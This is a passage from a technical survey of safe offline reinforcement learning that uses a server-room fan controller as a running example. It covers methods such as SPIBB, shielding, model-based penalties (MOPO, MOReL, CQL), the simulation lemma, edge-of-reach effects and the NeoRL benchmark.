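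The paper's main test problem is a grid of 25 states with 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and a V_max of 1. Suppose we want ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Under an earlier result, about 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair are enough. At one visit a minute, a single pair would take almost 16 years. SPIBB's theorem applies the requirement only to the pairs SPIBB is allowed to change, but its constant is four times as large. Without counting the estimated gain, it requires about 33 million visits to each of those pairs. Raising the discount to 0.99, so that the learner accounts for heat that builds up over an hour or more, multiplies these counts by 25.

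The experiments use thresholds such as 5 and 20, which make the first term of ζ about 256 and 128. Returns on this grid lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline's is 0.4, so no policy could lose more than 0.4. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for any policy the experiments produced. Even to rule out losing the baseline's entire return would take about 2 million visits per pair.

### What happened in the experiments

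On the grid, an agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The best possible return is 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing a new log of 10 to 10,000 trajectories and training a policy on it with every method. They reported the mean return and the average over the worst 1% of runs. The second is more useful to an owner who will train a policy this way only once.

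A learner that simply optimised the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were very poor, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained them only once or twice. If the log records a step away from the goal only once, and the agent happened to slip towards the goal that time, the estimated model predicts that the step reliably leads towards the goal.

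Pessimism alone did not solve this. A robust planner that maximised worst-case return, with no comparison to the baseline, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, and ignored the goal. Another method subtracted a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions. With a penalty of 0.003, it had one of the best mean returns, though some runs on small logs still performed very badly. At 0.002 it behaved like the unprotected learner, and at 0.004 it also began to ignore the goal. An owner with one log and no simulator would have no obvious way to choose the penalty.

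SPIBB was much less sensitive. With a threshold of 5, its worst 1% of runs stayed near or above the baseline, apart from a slight shortfall on the smallest logs. With a threshold of 20, it was safe throughout and still came close to the optimum on large logs. The variant without a guarantee did better than the guaranteed version, both on average and in the worst runs. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which tends to choose better-than-average actions. The actions it rarely takes are often bad, so dropping them is usually right. When they generated the logs with random actions instead, the guaranteed version did slightly better.

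Further tests used 50-state plants with random dynamics. When the baseline was poor, the unprotected learner did well and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the two versions of SPIBB remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. A well-tuned industrial controller is probably closer to the second case, where a new policy can improve performance only slightly but could make it much worse.

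The case for SPIBB is therefore mainly experimental. The theorem explains why copying the baseline helps and how the error shrinks with more data, but the thresholds that work in practice come from trial and error on small simulated problems.

### A baseline that never varies

In all of these experiments, the baseline took every action with nonzero probability in every state, but many plant controllers are deterministic. If the old controller always runs the fans fast on a hot afternoon, the log has no examples of medium or slow fans in that state. SPIBB marks both actions and gives them the baseline's probability, which is zero. The same happens in every other state, so the method returns the baseline unchanged, however long the log is. The variant also returns the baseline, because it can only lower the probability of marked actions, which is already zero.

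SPIBB needs this much data because it assumes nothing about how actions relate to each other. In the linear example of the previous section, six days of small random changes to the fan speed gave a good estimate of the fans' effect at other speeds. SPIBB treats each speed as a separate action and needs data on it in each state. Suppose the owner makes the controller choose medium fans 1% of the time, and a particular state accounts for 2% of all five-minute steps. The log would then gain about 21 examples of medium fans in that state per year, which is just enough for a threshold of 20 but far fewer than the millions the theorem requires.

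Outside knowledge can make up for missing visits, because the robust method can use error bounds from physics as well as from counts. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* gives the example of a battery operator who decides how much energy to buy or sell as the price changes. The operator knows how the battery charges and discharges, and the trades do not affect the price. Only the movements between ten price levels are uncertain, rather than the outcomes of 1,000 state-action pairs, and the log shows those movements whatever the operator did. The log can therefore support trades that the baseline never made. In simulation, the practical version of the method gave the best results in most cases, although each result averaged only five runs. This approach is harder to apply to a server room, because fan speed directly affects the uncertain part of the system.

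### Unknown baselines, softer limits and tighter bounds

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities. An owner can read them from the controller's program, unless human operators made some of the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the log instead, as the share of visits to a state in which each action occurred. They prove that the guarantee survives with an additional loss of up to

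(2·R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),

where R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of trajectories and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. On the 25-state grid, with δ′ = 0.025, keeping this extra loss below 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. The formula counts independent trajectories, not time steps. A cooling plant that has run without a break for five years has, strictly speaking, produced one. The owner could cut the log into days, but the proof would apply only if each day started afresh, independently of the day before.

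Another extension replaces the threshold with a budget. Soft-SPIBB lets the new policy move away from the baseline in any state as long as

Σ over actions of e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

so that changes to poorly recorded actions use up more of the budget ε. In the three-speed example, with e taken as 7/√N, the errors are about 0.42 for fast fans, 0.70 for medium and 1.57 for slow. Moving probability from fast to slow costs about 2 per unit. A budget of 0.5 therefore allows a move of 0.25, and with the values in the table this is the best use of it. The probability of slow fans rises from 5% to 30% on the evidence of 20 visits, a change that SPIBB forbids. For an action the log has never seen, the formula makes e infinite, so a deterministic baseline still stays as it is.

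Simão and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated helicopter with a continuous state and nine actions. Since exact states never repeat, they replaced counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contained. The baseline's average return was 2.27. The table shows how many of 1,000 trained policies beat that figure, and their average return. "Copied baseline" means a neural network had to learn the baseline from the log.

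| Method | 3,000 transitions: beat baseline | Average return | 10,000 transitions: beat baseline | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, copied baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB, known baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB, copied baseline | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |

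With 10,000 transitions, the copied baseline averaged only 1.88 when run alone, yet the policies built on it nearly always beat the original baseline. With 3,000 transitions, not knowing the baseline reduced performance much more. None of these results is guaranteed, because the theorems cover only finite sets of states. Even for finite sets, Soft-SPIBB's bound is looser than SPIBB's and depends on an assumption that rarely holds, as Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) note in *More for Less*.

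They contribute a tighter bound for SPIBB. The original formula includes the term 2^|S| because an action could lead to any of the |S| states. The new proof replaces this choice among many states with a chain of yes-or-no outcomes, which are easier to estimate. The first is whether the plant moves to the first state, the next is whether it moves to the second if not the first, and so on. The logarithm becomes ln(8·|S|²·|A|²/δ), and the algorithm stays the same.

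For the 25-state grid, the required count falls from about 33 million to 18 million visits per pair. The benefit grows with the size of the plant: for 10,000 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, the count falls from 8.9 billion to 33 million. A further refinement lowers it again, but Wienhöft and colleagues still need more than 10 million visits per pair for a plant with 100 states, which they call infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they started from an ordinary SPIBB threshold and used the new bounds to find lower thresholds with the same nominal ζ. On the grid, the best version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. The nominal guarantee was still far too weak to be useful, so the evidence for this gain is also experimental.

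### Adding a list of unsafe states

A guarantee about return does not enforce the temperature limit, however much data the owner has. Copying the baseline in poorly recorded states does not enforce it either, because changes to the controller elsewhere can bring the plant into those states more often.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield*, a filter that removes actions whose risk exceeds a limit θ. The owner specifies the unsafe states, the target states, and which transitions are possible. From the log, the method computes an interval for the probability of each transition. An action's risk is the chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, calculated using the worst probabilities within the intervals and assuming the safest available actions afterwards. The method divides the baseline's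 probability for the removed actions equally among the remaining ones, and SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every allowed action also meets the limit θ in the true plant. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole policy. Suppose θ is 0.2 and an action carries a 10% risk of immediate failure, after which a risk-free route is available. The shield allows the action, but if the new policy takes such an action ten times in a row instead of switching to the safe route, its total risk is about 65%. The researchers acknowledge that their shield does not account for past risk, which they left out to keep the computation manageable.

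This guarantee requires less data than the return guarantee, but still a considerable amount. On a grid with 64 states, 4 actions and three outcomes per action, the margin on each probability is about ±0.22 after 100 visits and ±0.07 after 1,000. With less data, every action in a state may fail the test. The method then allows the actions closest to passing, and the theorem no longer applies because it assumes that some action passes. The comparison with the original controller is also weaker, because improvement is now measured against the shielded baseline, which may earn less.

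In simulation, the shield helped most when data were scarce. On a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal, which is reasonable with so little data. The researchers judged safety from the return, because falling into a hole or meeting a ghost carried a negative reward. A positive average return therefore does not rule out occasional violations.

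The logs were also unlike those of a real plant. The baseline chose its action at random half of the time on three of the four problems, and 95% of the time on the fourth. Logs from a cautious controller would contain far less evidence about risky actions. If the controller is deterministic, the shield mostly has nothing to filter, because SPIBB already rejects actions the baseline never took.

### Replacing counts with prediction errors

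Counting works poorly when the state is a camera image or dozens of sensor readings, since almost every state is new. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, replace the counts with two average errors of a learned model, measured on data from the current policy: L_R for predicted rewards and L_P for predicted next states. They also limit how far the new policy may move. If D is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any action, they prove that

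true gain ≥ gain in the model − ζ, with

ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ],

where T is the average episode length and K measures how sharply values can differ between similar states.

This result is attractive to an owner because it ties improvement to something measurable, the model's error on data like the log. But it holds only if D is below 1/γ, so the new policy can raise the probability of an action by at most about 5% when γ = 0.95, and by about 1% when γ = 0.99. If the baseline chooses slow fans 5% of the time and γ = 0.99, the new policy may choose them at most 5.05% of the time. The limit is strict because small changes compound. Raising probabilities by a factor of D at each step can make a sequence of t actions D^t times as likely, and discounting keeps the total error finite only if γD is below 1.

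The accuracy requirement is strict too. With γ = 0.95, D = 1.02 and episodes of 100 steps, a ζ of 0.1 requires the combined error L_R/γ + K·L_P to be about 0.00002. The new policy must also use exactly the same set of actions as the old one in each state, which again rules out any change to a deterministic baseline.

Such small steps suit the paper's setting, where the learner runs each new policy, collects fresh data and takes another step. An owner with a fixed log gets only one step. The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, penalises large changes but does not forbid them. On 57 Atari games, it did better overall than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and than a version of PPO that had the same kind of learned model but no limits on how that model changes the policy. Delgrange and colleagues also tried training the policy on trajectories generated by the model, which is closer to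 what an owner with only a log would do. That version learned useful behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other methods, even though it kept collecting new data.

### A plant that changes

All of these guarantees assume that the plant has not changed since the log was recorded. Dust on the filters, a new row of servers or a repaired valve can violate this assumption. More data from before the change does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the plant used to behave. Wienhöft and colleagues point to separate extensions for changing dynamics and for partly hidden states, but the results above include neither.

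The 33 million visits reduce the error in a pair's next-state probabilities to about 0.00125, which uses up the whole margin of 0.1. In the worst case, a change of the same size in the plant could do equal damage, and real plants drift by much more than that between seasons. Discarding old records would keep the log current but lower the counts on which the guarantee depends.

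## How errors in a learned model become bad decisions

A neural network that predicts the next temperature usually needs far less data than SPIBB's table of counts, because it generalises between similar states. But its small errors add up over time just as the table's do, and it is harder to tell where they are.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh proved the *simulation lemma* in 2002. It limits how much one policy's return in a learned model can differ from its return in the real plant. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it for rewards between 0 and 1 as

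|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ·ε_T / (2·(1 − γ)²),

where V is the policy's real value from some starting state, V̂ is its value in the model, ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. If ε_T is 0.02, the model puts up to 1% of the probability on the wrong next states.

The error grows with the square of the horizon for two reasons. About 1/(1 − γ) steps contribute substantially to the return, and the model can predict the wrong next state at any of them. Each wrong prediction can then make all the later rewards wrong, and these add up to as much as another 1/(1 − γ). An error in the reward affects only its own step, so the total effect of reward errors grows linearly with the horizon.

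Lobel and Parr point out that the original proof lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ·(1 − ε_T/2)).

They prove that no smaller bound holds in general. With perfect reward predictions and ε_T = 0.02, the two bounds are:

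| Discount γ | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The same one-step error can therefore reduce the return by 8% over a short horizon and by 91% over a long one. In the worst case, a good state lasts forever in the model, but each step in the real plant carries a 1% chance of falling into a state that never earns reward again. The model's one-step prediction is right 99% of the time, yet with γ = 0.99 the real return is only about half of what the model predicts.

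This compares one policy in two plants. An owner who picks the policy that scores best in the model can lose up to twice as much relative to the true optimum, because the model may undervalue the optimal policy and overvalue the chosen one.

### Error under the new policy's states

The ε_T in the lemma is a maximum over all states, which held-out logs cannot measure. Another version, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves, uses an average:

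|V − V̂| ≤ (2γ / (1 − γ)²) · average model error,

where the error is the total variation distance (half the summed difference in probabilities). The average runs over the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits in the learned model. For a new controller, these are not the states and actions in the log.

In the earlier example, slow fans on a hot afternoon make up 0.01% of the logged minutes and 2% of the new policy's minutes. If the model has an error of 0.5 there and is perfect everywhere else, its average error on the log is 0.00005, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is about 1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Under the new policy, the average error is 0.01 and the bound is 198, which is above the top of the scale, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee. The owner can run the new policy in the model and see which states it visits, but has no records from those states to check the predictions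 against.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a third version, which does use the error on the logged data but adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the old one. That term remains even if the model fits the logged data perfectly.

In a plant with continuous temperatures, feedback also matters. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the gap between the predicted and real states after t steps by

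ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)),

where ε is the largest one-step error and L is the most that the plant and policy together can magnify a difference in one step. Consider the first plant from the earlier table, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, and a model that is off by 0.1 °C at each step. Under the baseline, a deviation shrinks to 0.6 of its size every five minutes, so the accumulated error never exceeds 0.25 °C. Under the gentler controller, it grows by a factor of 1.1, and after two hours the error can reach 8.8 °C. A test with the baseline running would show only the quarter of a degree.

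The paper's general formula is much more pessimistic than this, because it multiplies the plant's sensitivity by the policy's and does not account for how feedback can cancel a disturbance. For the baseline in this example, it gives L = 2.64 instead of 0.6, and the resulting bound on the return holds only for γ below about 0.38.

### Model exploitation

The bounds so far hold for any policy, including one the owner picks at random. An optimiser picks the policy with the highest predicted return, so it is likely to select one whose return the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good fan schedules, and its predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the best-looking schedule will seem about 3.2 units better than it is. With ten schedules the gap is about 1.5, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate even though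 the errors average zero.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes a model that is 99% accurate on average but fails on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. In the server room, the learned model might resemble the third plant in the earlier table, where the fans have no effect. An optimiser rewarded for saving electricity would then slow the fans as much as possible.

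Errors also multiply along a favourable sequence of steps. *SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates the distortion by dividing the model's probability for each step by the real one and multiplying these ratios together. If the model overestimates the probability of each step by 5%, it overestimates the probability of a 50-step sequence by a factor of more than 11. In the paper's small one-dimensional grid world, a slight bias in the model distorted the value estimates enough to change the agent's learned policy.

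Exploitation can appear late in training. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots in a learned model without any safeguard. The policies were often as good as those from the best model-free methods of the time, but on three of the four robots performance could drop quickly after a few hundred improvement steps. The researchers could see the drop because they also tested each policy in the true simulator. An owner with only a log could not run that test and so would not know when to stop training.

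### The same failure in value learning

Model-free methods have a similar weakness, because the maximum in the Q-learning equation also covers actions missing from the log. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training may never correct the estimated value of such an action, and that the maximum selects the action precisely when this estimate is too high.

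Suppose every minute gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99 and the true value of every state is −100. In one state, the network gives the unrecorded action "slow fans" a value of −20. The state one minute earlier then gets −1 + 0.99 × (−20) = −20.8, and the state ten minutes earlier gets about −28. These estimates are far too high, and the log contains no data that would correct them. A neural network makes this worse, because raising the values of recorded states also tends to raise the values of similar unrecorded states, which then raise the targets again. This feedback can make the estimates grow without limit while the policy gets worse.

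Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, compared a standard model-free method with a standard model-based one, both without any protection. They tested both on D4RL, a widely used collection of logs from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With varied logs from HalfCheetah, a running robot, the model-free method scored −2.4 and the model-based method scored 47.3. They suggest that a dynamics model has an advantage because it learns from every recorded transition by ordinary supervised training, without having to estimate its own targets.

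### The remedies of 2020

Several groups proposed remedies in 2020, and most later methods build on them. They all rely on pessimism, but apply it at different points.

*MOPO* changes the reward. It trains an ensemble of neural networks on the log, runs short simulated sequences from recorded states, and trains the policy on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If u really is an upper bound on the error, and λ is large enough, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the true return. Yu and colleagues then prove that the learned policy earns at least

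J(π) − 2λ · (discounted sum of u along π's path in the model)

for every policy π. Choosing π to be the baseline gives a guarantee relative to the baseline. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, their general formula sets λ to 99. If u is 0.001 at every step of the baseline's path, the sum is 0.1 and the guaranteed return is within about 20 units of the baseline's, on a scale of 100.

The practical version has no such guarantee, because nobody knows the true error. MOPO's original penalty used the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble, though later accounts often describe it as ensemble disagreement. The standard deviation mostly measures how noisy the plant is, while disagreement is meant to show where data are missing. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that other researchers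 later tried further measures in MOPO, including disagreement.

The penalty still helped, especially on new tasks. In one test, the logs showed a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. The best recorded attempt scored 2,312 under the new reward. MOPO averaged 2,531, while training with the same kind of model but no penalty averaged 14. The logs covered an entire training run, with many good and bad attempts, so they were much more varied than a cautious controller's.

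*MOReL* changes the simulated plant. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and, for each state-action pair, measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, they treat the pair as unknown. Choosing an unknown pair sends the simulated plant to a state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward at every step from then on. The policy trains in this modified plant. If the predictions for every known pair are accurate to within α, the return in the modified plant can exceed the true return by at most about 2γ·R_max·α/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward, plus a term for errors in the starting state.

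This caution can reduce performance, especially if a good policy would enter unknown territory early. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, MOReL can lose up to 73 units if the optimal policy reaches an unknown pair after 100 steps, but only about 1.3 if it takes 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case. Yu and colleagues argue for a softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar conditions, though whether that is an advantage depends on what can happen during those steps.

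*MBOP*, the method of Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, keeps its plans close to the logged actions. It trains three ensembles: a dynamics model, a clone of the baseline, and a function that predicts the return over a fixed number of later steps. At each step, the controller

1. generates many action sequences by adding noise to the clone's choices and mixing in the previous plan,
2. simulates each sequence with a single member of the ensemble,
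3. adds up the predicted rewards and the predicted return after the last step,
4. averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those with high returns, and
5. applies the first action and plans again.

The return predictor avoids the runaway values described above because it learns from recorded totals and doesn't take a maximum over untried actions. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold report policies that outperformed the recorded behaviour after only 5,000 steps of data, or 100 seconds of simulated operation. In the server room, 5,000 five-minute steps would take about 17 days. As before, though, logs from a baseline that never varies would not show how the added noise affects the temperature.

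*CQL*, from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), changes the value estimates directly. It fits Q by minimising

α · (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions) + ½ · (average squared error in the Q-learning equation).

When values are stored in a table with one entry per action, CQL replaces the value T that an ordinary update would give with T − α·(μ/β − 1), where μ is the new policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share of the log. In the three-speed example, the estimates were −10 for fast fans, −8 for medium and −5 for slow. Suppose the new policy chooses them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and α is 0.5. Slow fans make up only 5% of the log, so their value drops from −5 to −10.5. Medium changes to −8.1 and fast rises to about −9.6, so medium becomes the best choice. For an action that never occurs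 in the log, β is zero and the formula sets no lower limit on the value. In a real network, the value stops falling at a point that depends on the network and the training.

With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is below its true value on average. Levine and colleagues caution that the estimate tends to be too low. The learner may then reject good actions along with dangerous ones.

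Newer methods have overtaken all four on the standard benchmarks, but many still use a penalty. MOBILE (2023) penalises uncertainty about the next state's value rather than about the state itself, so it ignores disagreements that don't affect the return. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to real robots, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents uncertainty penalties as a standard part of model-based offline learning. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows MOReL but ends the simulation when it leaves the data and gives zero reward from then on. This discourages leaving only if ordinary rewards are positive. In the server room every reward is negative, so the owner would first have to shift the rewards above zero.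 Otherwise, leaving the data would improve the learner's score by ending the electricity charges.

### When the true dynamics make things worse

To test whether model error is the whole problem, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the robot simulator itself and left everything else unchanged. With no model error, the uncertainty penalties become zero, so all methods of this type reduce to the same procedure. The table compares MOBILE with RAVL, which Sims and colleagues designed, on three D4RL datasets.

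| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |

The failure arises because these methods usually simulate only a few steps from each recorded state, to keep model errors from compounding. Some states can then appear only at the end of a sequence. In the server room, a five-minute simulation from a recorded 24 °C might reach 26 °C only in the last minute. The learner uses its estimated value for 26 °C to update the values of earlier states, but it never simulates an action from 26 °C, so nothing corrects that estimate. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*. They cause the same problem in model-based methods that unrecorded actions cause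 in Q-learning.

Two further tests support this explanation. First, errors in the rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated values, but the rewards in the simulated data stayed below 10. Second, in a simple two-dimensional world with known dynamics, the learned policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Correcting the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states that came up in training, solved the problem completely. That correction requires knowing the true values, so RAVL instead trains many value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates.

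Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because the model also tends to be uncertain near the edge of reach. A better model could therefore make an owner's tuned controller worse. This does not mean that model error is harmless, since, as they note, models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. A room model trained on logs that contain no slow fans in hot weather can have both model error and the edge-of-reach problem.

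### Long simulations without a penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) use a method called NEUBAY to argue that if short simulations cause the overestimation, longer ones might remove the need for pessimism. After H simulated steps, the learner's target consists of H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the final state. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 50 in that final value adds 47.5 to the target after 5 steps, 6.7 after 200 and 0.3 after 500.

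Model errors have more time to grow in longer simulations, so NEUBAY protects against them in other ways. It trains 100 networks to model the plant and uses only one of them throughout each simulation. The networks include layer normalisation, which rescales internal signals and keeps predictions from growing out of control. A simulation stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. The policy also has a memory, so it can work out from recent results which model best fits the real plant and adapt to it.

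The table shows average scores on 12 D4RL datasets when Ni and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard NEUBAY | 80.1 |
| 20 networks / 5 networks | 71.6 / 65.9 |
| Penalty weight 0.2 / 1 / 5 | 80.4 / 73.1 / 57.4 |
| Stop at the 99.9th / 99th / 90th percentile of disagreement in the log | 69.6 / 45.1 / 22.5 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 |

Stopping early did the most damage, and the failed runs had greatly inflated values, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. A small penalty made almost no difference on average but had large effects on individual datasets. On one Hopper dataset with narrow coverage, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalised method averaged 83.6 on the same 12 datasets. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, the category closest to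 a cautious controller's log.

Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing the final policies in the true simulator, and the methods they compare against were tuned the same way. An owner without such a simulator cannot do this. NEUBAY also stops its simulations when the models in the ensemble disagree too much, so it still depends on that disagreement to detect unfamiliar conditions.

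The two camps mostly agree that truncated simulations inflate values and that something has to counteract this. But pessimistic methods maximise the result in the worst plausible plant, while NEUBAY maximises the average over plausible plants. Suppose a new fan policy would save 30 units in 90% of the plausible server rooms and lose 100 in the other 10%. Its average gain is 17 units, so NEUBAY's objective favours it over the baseline, whereas a worst-case objective rejects it.

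The argument for averaging also holds only if the policy can learn after it starts running. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. A heavily penalised policy stays with that machine forever. NEUBAY's policy tries the second machine and switches if it pays better. If it doesn't, the policy has made only a few poor plays. In a server room, trying the unknown option means slowing the fans on a hot afternoon, and one bad try could damage equipment. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the penalties where safety matters most.

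### Models trained for the decision

Another approach, *value-aware* training, gives more weight to model errors that change the value of the next state. Ordinary training treats an error of half a degree the same at 20 °C as at 26.8 °C, although only the second can hide a breach of the 27 °C limit. Value-aware training would give the second more weight if the reward or cost reflects the limit.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to control pessimism in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. They start from RAMBO, a 2022 method that trains the model to fit the log while also making the policy's value as low as possible. RAMBO gives the second goal a weight of only 0.0003. When they raised the weight to 0.05 or 0.1 on a HalfCheetah dataset, the estimated values fell sharply, and at 0.1 training collapsed.

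Their own method, ROMI, considers all states within a distance ξ of each recorded next state and trains the model to predict a state whose value matches the lowest value among them. If the recorded temperature is 26 °C, ξ is half a degree and hotter is worse, the model learns to predict a state as bad as 26.5 °C. An engineer can relate half a degree to the plant much more easily than a weight of 0.0003.

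Matching values alone is not enough, because very different states can have the same value. A warm room with a light load might have the same value as a cool room with a heavy one, but the two will develop differently. Qiao and colleagues therefore also train the model to predict the recorded states, and adjust the weight of each record so that the model still gets the values right. Their method, ROMI, did much better than RAMBO on the benchmarks. Its bound on the value error still includes a term for how well the model generalises to simulated states, which can't be measured from the log.

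Dann and colleagues go further and train the model against an opponent. The opponent searches for the policy whose return in the model differs most from its real return, and the model then learns to reduce that difference. They prove that this search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a measure of the model's one-step error as the reward. In their experiments, the method reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the method collects new data wherever the opponent finds a weakness, which an owner with a fixed log cannot do. The weaknesses found could still help the owner decide which short tests to run first.

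### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Most of these remedies use disagreement within an ensemble to detect missing data, which often works when the data are varied. In one of NEUBAY's HalfCheetah models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.80. But the networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. MOReL's theorem requires a guarantee that the model is accurate in every known region, while its practical version relies on agreement among four networks instead. Qiao and colleagues also note that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable.

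The server room from the earlier table shows how badly this can fail. The log fixes only a − 1.2b = 0.6. Suppose the owner fits 100 linear models to a long log by gradient descent, all starting from a = 0 and b = 0. They all end up near the same solution, a = 0.25 and b = −0.30, because it is the closest one to the starting point. Each model fits the log almost perfectly, and the models barely disagree at any fan speed, but they all predict that slowing the fans cools the room. Under the gentler controller, they predict that a deviation shrinks to about 0.3 of its size at each step, but in the first plant it grows by a factor of 1.1.

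Random starting points would make the networks' predictions differ, but how much they differ would depend on how far apart the owner set those points, and more data from the same controller would not change it. A confounding variable, such as the unlogged job schedule, can also bias every network's predictions in the same way.

An ensemble is more informative if its members differ in ways that reflect real uncertainty about the plant. If physics limits b to between 0.2 and 0.5, the owner can fix b at several values in that range and fit a to the log for each one. Across these models, the gentler controller multiplies a deviation by between 0.8 and 1.1 per step, so the planner has at least one plausible model in which the room overheats.

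## Simulation benchmarks with data from conservative policies

Most of the scores in the previous section come from D4RL, whose logs differ greatly from those of a working plant. Some are the full record of a simulated robot learning by trial and error, including many random actions. Others come from a partly trained policy that adds random variation to every action. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) objected that plant operators would never allow so much experimenting, so these logs make offline methods look better than they would be in practice. They built a benchmark with narrower data, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues extended in a 2022 version under the same title.

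### How NeoRL produces its logs

For each simulated task, the researchers trained a policy online until it stopped improving and called the best result the expert. They also saved policies that reached about 25%, 50% and 75% of the expert's return as low-, medium- and high-quality baselines. To record the logs, they took each baseline's normal action about 80% of the time and added random variation the other 20%. In simulators that are very random, they added no variation.

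The logs contain 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trajectories, and a robot trajectory lasts up to 1,000 steps. At the server room's pace of one step every five minutes, 100 full-length trajectories would take nearly a year to record and 10,000 would take 95 years, so the smallest log is the realistic one for a slow plant. Qin and colleagues give the similar example of a power network that records only about 52 week-long trajectories a year.

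The 2022 version has 52 datasets. They cover three robots, energy storage in buildings, stock trading, sales promotions and the Industrial Benchmark, which imitates the delays and noise of turbines and chemical reactors. Even these logs are probably more informative than those of many real plants, because each training set mixes data from three different baselines of similar quality, and switching between controllers adds excitation.

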